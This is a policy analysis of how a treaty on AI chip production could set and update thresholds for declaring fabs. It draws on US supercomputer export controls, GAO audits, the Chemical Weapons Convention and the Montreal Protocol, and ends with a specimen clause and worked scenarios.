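US export controls on computers are the best historical test of a fixed performance threshold. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to regulate supercomputer sales jointly. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), they at first kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines, then replaced it in 1991 with a limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). That same year, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete.

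The table gives the main limits. From 1996 they are the limits for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Engineers' workstations |
| 1993 | 1,500 | Widely sold machines at 4,000–5,000 by mid-1995 |
| 1995 | 7,000 | Further growth in widely sold machines |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Faster mass-market processors |
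| February 2000 | 20,000 | Four-processor computers at about 24,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Clusters at up to 70,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Servers with 32 processors at about 190,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A new metric in 2006 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in 11 years, and officials announced five of the increases within 30 months. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). Many people therefore had a home computer that would have needed a licence for export to China in 1996.

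Raising the limits reduced the burden on ordinary trade. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

GAO sharply criticized how officials chose the numbers. In 1996 they set a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in countries such as China, although a study they had commissioned concluded that nobody could control machines below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. The officials could not explain the choice to GAO's auditors. GAO also faulted the study for offering no empirical evidence that such machines were uncontrollable.

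Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective. A buyer could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster that far exceeded the limit for a single machine. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory cautioned that clusters were harder to run than to build, but the knowledge needed to build them was available worldwide, including in China and India.

Officials had also looked mostly at what was available to buy, although the law required them to consider every military use that a higher limit would allow. Their report for the August 2000 increase covered 22 such uses, while GAO counted 172 in a government-funded study. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for the January 2002 increase, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, again focused on availability.

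Computer companies had good commercial reasons to press for higher limits, and Goodman and colleagues observed that the government tended to put off reviews until that pressure built up. A chip treaty could face the same problem. Owners of phone-chip fabs would have similar reasons to press for higher thresholds, but no industry stands to gain from lowering a threshold to account for better algorithms.

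### The metric that replaced MTOPS

By 2000, MTOPS itself no longer measured performance well. GAO reported that it depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added that the MTOPS formula counted low-precision arithmetic, which could overstate an ordinary computer's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

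The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit speed)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for others. Vector machines were especially useful for military work. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second after weighting), so a computer made of non-vector processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed a licence.

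GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that even with the new formula, the government still had not fully examined foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security, as the law required it to.

The limit still went out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops because large database servers were about to exceed the old limit. The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, expected the new figure to leave room for "a few years' growth".

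Leaving out low-precision arithmetic made sense when the main worry was nuclear weapons design, because it made the formula a better measure of a computer's value for that purpose. But AI chips do most of their work in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so the formula leaves out most of their useful performance. The United States therefore had to write separate limits when it restricted AI chips in 2022.

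### The 1995 method

Goodman and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to set the limit. They argued that computer export controls made sense only if some important military work needed very fast computers, countries of concern were able to do that work, and governments could control the machines.

They derived two bounds from these premises, with a sensible limit lying between them. The lower bound is the performance of the fastest computer that governments cannot control, or of the fastest one that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. The upper bound is the performance needed for the least demanding dangerous use that requires a faster computer than the lower bound.

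They decided which machines were uncontrollable by considering each machine's size and cost, how many units existed, how easily owners could upgrade it, and whether resellers sold it. They estimated what dangerous uses needed by asking people who did that work what the smallest adequate computer would be.

In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research uses began at about 7,000, leaving a narrow gap above the lower bound, and a group of battlefield uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. The paper projected that the lower bound would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, above the level where the military research uses began. It recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

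The upper bound was moving too. Goodman and colleagues noted that the computing power needed for a given problem tends to fall as algorithms improve, while the power of uncontrollable computers rises. The two bounds therefore converge unless new, more demanding uses appear. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most military uses would be possible on uncontrollable computers before the end of the decade.

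GAO identified a weakness in the method, which is that both bounds rest on judgement. The study's thresholds for how many units would be hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. It also took its list of dangerous uses from American programmes because the US government knew little about what other countries could do. Still, the method required officials to state what they were trying to prevent, which they had mostly avoided doing.

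### Whether chip production has such a gap

The method needs some adjustment for a declaration, because a declaration does not stop anyone from acquiring anything. The lower bound becomes the most capable plant a state could run without other states finding it. The upper bound becomes the least capable plant that could supply enough chips to break the agreement.

For process nodes, a threshold of 16/14 nm seems low enough to cover the plants that matter and high enough that a state would struggle to hide a plant that meets it. A 14 nm fab of ordinary commercial size could, in two to four days, start all the wafers needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations. About 50 fabs worldwide can make logic at 16/14 nm and below, well under the 200 units at which Goodman and colleagues thought tracking might become difficult. Fabs are also far larger than computers and aren't sold through resellers, and commercial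 databases already list most fabs on much older nodes.

That gap could narrow from both sides. Better algorithms will make smaller and older plants dangerous, perhaps including some at 28 nm. If small fabs became easier to build, or used lithography machines became harder to trace, states could hide more capable plants.

Quantity thresholds already leave hardly any margin above what inspectors can detect. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents comes to less than half a wafer, too little for an inspector to reliably notice missing. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs 190 wafers, which leaves more margin, but if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the same capability would need just one wafer in less than five years. With 6-fold improvement a year, it would reach that point in about three years.

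The lower bound also has to account for chips that states already have. If inspectors lost track of one in every 2,500 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, a state could do the same run without making any new chips, and no threshold for fabs would prevent it.

The MTOPS limits failed because they applied to single machines, which buyers could combine. A production threshold that applied only to single plants would have the same flaw if a state could spread its output across many exempt ones. Scher and Thiergart similarly warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so governments may have to monitor fairly small sites.

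### Changes in how chips are made

A threshold can also fail when engineers find another way to get the same result. Russia, China and India responded to their weak chip industries in the 1980s and 1990s by combining many modest processors. India's Param 8600, introduced in 1992, used 64 processors that anyone could buy. Goodman and colleagues report that export restrictions on foreign supercomputers were one reason for building it. Soviet designers built many inventive machines, but few met their users' needs.

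Chipmakers without EUV scanners now have an incentive to stack dies instead of shrinking transistors. A chip made by bonding two 14 nm logic dies together can have twice the computing power of a single die, but a 7 nm threshold would not cover it because the node is still 14 nm. Memory makers already build flash in vertical layers, and stacking was one reason US officials rewrote their DRAM definition.

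Computing inside memory would be a bigger change. If engineers could make it work for large models, a DRAM fab could produce AI chips without a separate logic die, and a threshold written for logic fabs would not cover it.

Node names are also becoming less useful. Intel's 18A and TSMC's A13 are named in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), and SMIC's N+3 has no size in its name. The 2016 roadmap behind the US definition will help less as designs diverge from its projections.

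Thresholds based on transistor shape have held up better so far. A treaty written in 2015 might well have named FinFETs, the most advanced transistors then in mass production, and would now miss fabs that have moved entirely to gate-all-around designs. The term "non-planar" covers both, and would probably cover the next design too, in which manufacturers stack one transistor on top of another. But it will also cover more and more ordinary chips, since FinFETs are no longer confined to expensive processors.

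## Fixed, indexed, ratcheted and renegotiated thresholds

Because the two drifts call for opposite corrections, a treaty needs a rule for changing its thresholds. Drafters can fix a number permanently, tie it to an index, schedule its changes in advance, let it move in only one direction, let a technical body set it, or leave it for the parties to renegotiate. The choice matters mainly when states disagree or do nothing, because each method then leaves a different threshold in force.

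### Fixed numbers

Nobody can manipulate a fixed threshold after states sign the agreement. A state knows in 2026 which plants it will have to declare in 2036, and companies gain nothing by lobbying for a new number. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

A limit in kilotons could stay fixed for decades because a kiloton does the same damage every year. But an H100-equivalent can train a more capable model each year, so a fixed limit on chips becomes looser over time.

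### Indexed thresholds

An index updates the threshold without a new agreement each time. For example, a plant might have to declare if its chips had at least a third of the TPP of the fastest commercial AI chip. When that chip was Nvidia's A100, the threshold would have been about 1,660. The H100 would have raised it to about 5,280. Plants making A100s, which have a TPP of 4,992, would then no longer have had to declare, even though the A100 was as fast as before and better algorithms had made it more useful.

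A threshold set as a share of world output has the same fault on a larger scale. An exemption might start at 8,000 H100-equivalents a year in 2026 and stay at the same share of the AI computing power that all plants produce. If production kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the exemption would reach about 780,000 H100-equivalents a year by 2031, enough for nearly 100 training runs a year of 10²⁶ operations each.

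The United States already uses one index of this kind. Its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips caps a product's shipments to China at half of its US shipments and requires the exporter to state how many units it has shipped in the United States, according to the Federal Register (2026). The exporter can therefore raise the limit by selling more there.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, a bill that Representative John Moolenaar introduced in April. It concerns US exports to China and other rivals, not a treaty. Each year the Commerce Department would:

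1. identify the AI chips that companies from rival countries both design and make in China
2. discard any chip whose makers could not supply at least 25% of those countries' annual demand
3. set the export limit at no more than 110% of the performance of the best remaining chip

If no chip passed the 25% test, the department would refuse all sales. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) presents this as a clear standard that companies could predict.

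In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Moolenaar argued that an export limit tied to American chips, such as a rule that China may buy the fourth-best one, would rise with every new Nvidia generation (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). A limit slightly above China's own best chip, he wrote, would keep Chinese buyers dependent on American hardware without helping them much.

The index is hard to measure. If the rivals' demand were 2 million chips a year, a chip would need production of 500,000 to count. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000. Even if all of that output were one model, sales would end completely under the low estimate and be allowed under the high one. The letter proposes relying on an annual assessment by US intelligence agencies, which China could neither check nor accept in a treaty.

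An index also gives states a reason to distort it. Under the SCALE Act, China could buy better chips by appearing more capable, which is why the bill excludes prototypes. A state declaring its production capacity would usually gain by appearing less capable.

### The scheduled increase to 40 billion transistors

With a schedule, negotiators settle future changes while they are already bargaining, and each change then happens unless somebody stops it. The January 2025 US rule does this with the transistor limit below which a certified package escapes the presumption that it is an AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these limits:

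| Exports completed in | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Not stated |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 looks like a drafting error. The bureau presumably meant the limit to stay at 35 billion, but the literal wording returns it to 30 billion for that year. A treaty should use "from 2027" instead of "in 2027".

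The split between the two columns handles the two drifts well. Ordinary chips gain transistors with each new node, and few of them use HBM. PhoneArena's *Intel says it will stuff one trillion transistors in a package* gives 8.5 billion transistors for the iPhone 11's processor, made at 7 nm, and nearly 16 billion for the iPhone 14 Pro's, made at 4 nm. The limit rises to allow for chips like these, but it does not rise for AI chips with HBM.

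But the limit rises by only a third between 2025 and 2029, or about 7% a year, whereas the iPhone processor's transistor count grew by about 23% a year over those three generations. At that pace, the processor would have passed 30 billion transistors in 2025 and would pass 40 billion in 2027, two years before the limit reaches that level. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek can ignore the limit because they are on the bureau's list of approved designers, so the schedule is mainly useful to designers without that status.

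The split also depends on AI chips continuing to use HBM. A 40-billion-transistor chip with the H100's performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 7,900, well above the main US limit of 4,800. If that chip used another kind of memory, the schedule would help it avoid the presumption.

The rule was still in effect in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). The 2025 text schedules the first increase for 1 January 2027.

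Scheduled dates can also slip. The 2025 rule required designers in Taiwan and certain other countries to apply for approval by 13 April 2026 to keep their authorised status. Six days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved it to 31 December. A single agency can do this at any time. Under a treaty, a government would need other governments' consent to stop a scheduled step. This would make the schedule more reliable, but a bad forecast would be harder to correct.

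### Ratchets

The SCALE Act also contains a ratchet. The export limit could not fall below the previous year's unless the Commerce Secretary told Congress in writing that a specific security threat required it. Since a higher limit allows more sales, the ratchet protects American chip companies and their Chinese customers. Someone worried about China's computing power would instead want a ratchet that kept the limit from rising.

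The ratchet can also conflict with the 25% test. Suppose a Chinese chip meets 30% of demand one year, and demand then grows by half while production stays the same. The chip now meets only 20%. The test would require the department to refuse all sales, but the ratchet would forbid it to lower the limit.

A tightening ratchet on a declaration threshold would let the parties add plants to the register but never remove any. That suits states that fear secret production, and it allows for better algorithms, which let fewer chips do the same work. It would burden owners of ordinary fabs, whose plants would stay on the register however little they had to do with AI. The parties also could not undo a mistake, such as a new memory definition that accidentally covered every DRAM fab, so cautious negotiators would insist on a very narrow threshold at the start.

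A loosening ratchet would please fab owners and would slowly empty the register as chips improved. The US computer limits of 1991 to 2006 worked much like this, although no law required it. A ratchet seems safest in an emergency power, where an official has to act on incomplete evidence. If the official can only add plants, and only for a few months, a mistake does little harm.

### Delegation to a technical body

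Delegating the decision lets people who understand chipmaking make it within weeks. Under Article III of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the Coalition Technical Body proposes changes to technical definitions, including those for chip production. Each member of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can veto these changes.

The draft doesn't make clear whether a change to the definitions takes effect if the council doesn't respond. Article XIV allows the technical body to "change specific definitions" subject to the veto, which suggests that a change takes effect unless a member blocks it. But Article III describes the body as proposing changes and requires consensus for the council's own "proactive" decisions. If silence counts as consent, the body can keep the definitions current without waiting for governments to act. Either government could block a change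 by doing nothing if the council has to approve it.

Two provisions that would help keep the definitions for chip production current also leave it out. The first is the director's thirty-day emergency power. The second is Article XIII, under which the technical body tests new AI models to find out whether the limits on training, chip clusters, chip use and research need revising. If those tests showed that much smaller training runs had become dangerous, the body would have a reason to lower the training limit but no instruction to reconsider which fabs must declare. Drafters could fix both gaps by adding Article VI to the list of articles each provision covers.

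More generally, the director is not fully independent. The Executive Council appoints the director and can recall them, so a director may hesitate to propose anything that the United States or China dislikes.

American legislators have been wary of delegation too. Under the SCALE Act, the Commerce Department could not revise its performance metrics until two years after its first assessment, and would then have to give 90 days' notice. Either of two congressional committees could stop it from altering or removing a metric, though not from adding one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Brian Mast offered in June, would let the Bureau of Industry and Security revise chip limits, but only after a two-year wait, followed by 30 days' consultation with Congress and a majority vote of an interagency committee. Two years is a long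 time to freeze a definition, because if algorithms improve threefold a year, the computation needed for a given ability falls ninefold in that time.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's faster procedure

Renegotiation has the best claim to legitimacy, since no state has to accept a duty it did not agree to, but it can let a single state block a change for all the others. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an ordinary amendment needs a special conference, which meets only if a third of the member states support the idea within 30 days. A majority of all members must then vote in favour, with none against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify the amendment. Scher and colleagues note that states have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty.

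The Convention therefore has a simpler procedure for technical changes:

1. A state sends its proposal to the Director-General of the OPCW, who evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the council recommends adoption, the change is approved unless a state objects within another 90 days.
4. If any state objects, the conference of all member states decides at its next session. A two-thirds majority is enough if consensus fails.
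5. The change normally takes effect for every member 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval.

If nobody objects, the process takes about a year. An objection causes delay, but it is not a veto.

The first changes to the Convention's lists of chemicals tested this procedure. In March 2018 attackers used an unlisted nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such agents to Schedule 1. According to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), the council recommended adoption 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. One state then objected, so the decision passed to the conference.

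Meanwhile Russia had made its own proposal, which also met an objection, and Russia revised it after talks with the other three governments. The conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019, more than 13 months after the first was made. They took effect in June 2020, about 27 months after the attack.

This is a fairly encouraging precedent for cooperation between hostile governments, because each side got a text it wanted. But the change took effect a discouraging 20 months after the first proposal. In that time, a fab with 25,000 wafer starts a month would start half a million wafers.

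Chip negotiators should also not copy one limit of the procedure. Every change to the lists of chemicals can use it, but changes to most other technical rules qualify only if they are purely administrative or technical. A state that did not want to declare its 28 nm fabs would argue that a change requiring it to do so was political. A chip treaty could prevent this dispute by putting all changes to its threshold annex through the faster procedure.

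### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can change the limits on chemicals it already covers by adopting an "adjustment", which can bind even a state that voted against it. An ordinary amendment applies only to states that ratify it, as the notice printed with *Decision IX/1. Further adjustments with regard to Annex A substances* (1997) explains.

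Under the *Montreal Protocol*, parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. They try to reach consensus but can adopt it by a two-thirds majority as a last resort. The decision binds all parties and normally takes effect six months after official notice, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

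Originally, the states in the majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The 1990 London Amendment, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced this test with two separate majorities, one among developing countries that qualify for special treatment and one among the other parties. This shifted some of the power to block a decision from big consumers to poorer countries.

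The parties have used this power regularly. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Three early ones took eight to ten months from adoption to entry into force:

- June 1990 to March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990)
- November 1992 to September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*
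- December 1995 to August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996)

Including six months' notice, the whole process takes 14 to 16 months, longer than an uncontested change to the chemical weapons lists but shorter than the contested change of 2018–2020.

The parties can adjust only what the treaty specifies. To gain the power to adjust figures for chemicals' warming effect as well, they had to amend the treaty (the amendment's text is in the Canada Treaty Series). In a chip treaty, a power to adjust process nodes might likewise not cover a new kind of plant, such as one that bonds DRAM onto old logic dies. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more flexible because its faster procedure can be used to add new chemicals.

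A double majority could work for chips, with one majority among parties that host declared plants and another among the rest. Weighting votes by production capacity would be harder, because so much of the world's advanced logic capacity is in Taiwan, which China would not accept as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the agreement without signing it, which would leave it without a vote.

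| Procedure | What a change needs | Time from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, ordinary amendment | A majority of all members, none against, then ratification | No limit |
| Chemical weapons, technical change | No objection within 90 days | About 12 months |
| Chemical weapons, contested technical change | A decision by the conference | About 20 months in 2018–2020 |
| Ozone, adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with both majorities | About 14–16 months |
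| MIRI draft, definition of a chip plant | No veto by the United States or China | Not stated |

### A specimen clause

The clause below combines a default schedule, a technical review and an emergency power. It does not come from any treaty proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. A state shall declare every plant that can make logic dies at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors. From 1 January 2030 it shall also declare every plant that can make logic dies at 28 nm or below.
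2. A declared plant need not report its output by chip model if all its dies go into packages that have no HBM and fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion from 1 January 2029 and to 40 billion from 1 January 2031.
3. The technical body shall review paragraphs 1 and 2 every year and may propose any change to them, including new kinds of plant. A proposal takes effect after 90 days unless a party objects. If one does, the parties shall vote within 60 days. Adoption requires two-thirds of the parties, including a majority of those with declared plants and a majority of those without.
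4. If the director of the technical body has credible evidence that an undeclared plant is making AI chips or preparing to, the director may order its host state to declare it within 14 days, along with any other plant that uses the same process. The technical body shall propose a permanent rule within 30 days. The order lapses after 180 days unless the parties have adopted one.

The schedule corrects for each drift separately. Paragraph 1 adds older plants, because better algorithms will make them matter more, and paragraph 2 relaxes reporting for ordinary chips as they grow. Both changes happen even if the parties reach no further agreement. The periods in the last two paragraphs are also consistent, since 30 days to propose a rule, 90 for objections and 60 for a vote add up to 180.

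Suppose that in early 2028 a phone company moves to a new process, and its processor grows from 28 to 33 billion transistors. The register does not change, because the fab already had to declare. But the processor now exceeds the limit in paragraph 2, so the fab has to start reporting its output by model.

The technical body tests a sample, finds that it would make a poor AI chip, and proposes bringing forward the increase to 35 billion. The process takes 90 days if nobody objects and up to 150 if somebody does. If the vote fails, the fab has to wait until January 2029 for the increase. Until then it files some unnecessary reports, but all AI chips are still reported.

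The higher limit would also help anyone designing AI chips without HBM. At the H100's performance per transistor, another 5 billion transistors would add about 990 TPP to each package. The technical body might do better to exempt the phone processor by name and leave the general limit unchanged.

**A rival makes AI chips on an older node.** Suppose that in mid-2027 a rival state begins making AI chips at 28 nm with flat transistors, in a fab with 25,000 wafer starts a month. Paragraph 1 would not cover the fab until 2030. Another government shows the director a chip taken from one of the rival's data centres, and the director issues an order.

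The fab can start about 11,500 wafers in the 14 days before the declaration is due. If each wafer yielded two H100-equivalents, less than half the estimate for a V100-class chip, those wafers would yield 23,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly three training runs of 10²⁶ operations a year. Over the 20 months that the contested chemical weapons change took, the fab would produce about a million. Even the emergency procedure is too slow to stop a determined state from making a useful number of chips, but other states would learn from it where the fab is and how large it is.

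The technical body proposes by day 30 that every 28 nm plant making AI chips should declare its production capacity. The rival objects, and the parties vote by day 180, when they can outvote the rival under paragraph 3.

The United States and China would probably not accept that, and either might insist on the veto it has under the MIRI draft. A rival with a veto could defeat the permanent rule and let the order lapse. The draft also requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, so another state that gave notice on the day of the order would remain bound for about six months after the rival's duty to declare had ended. If the veto has to stay, emergency orders should last at least as long as the notice period.
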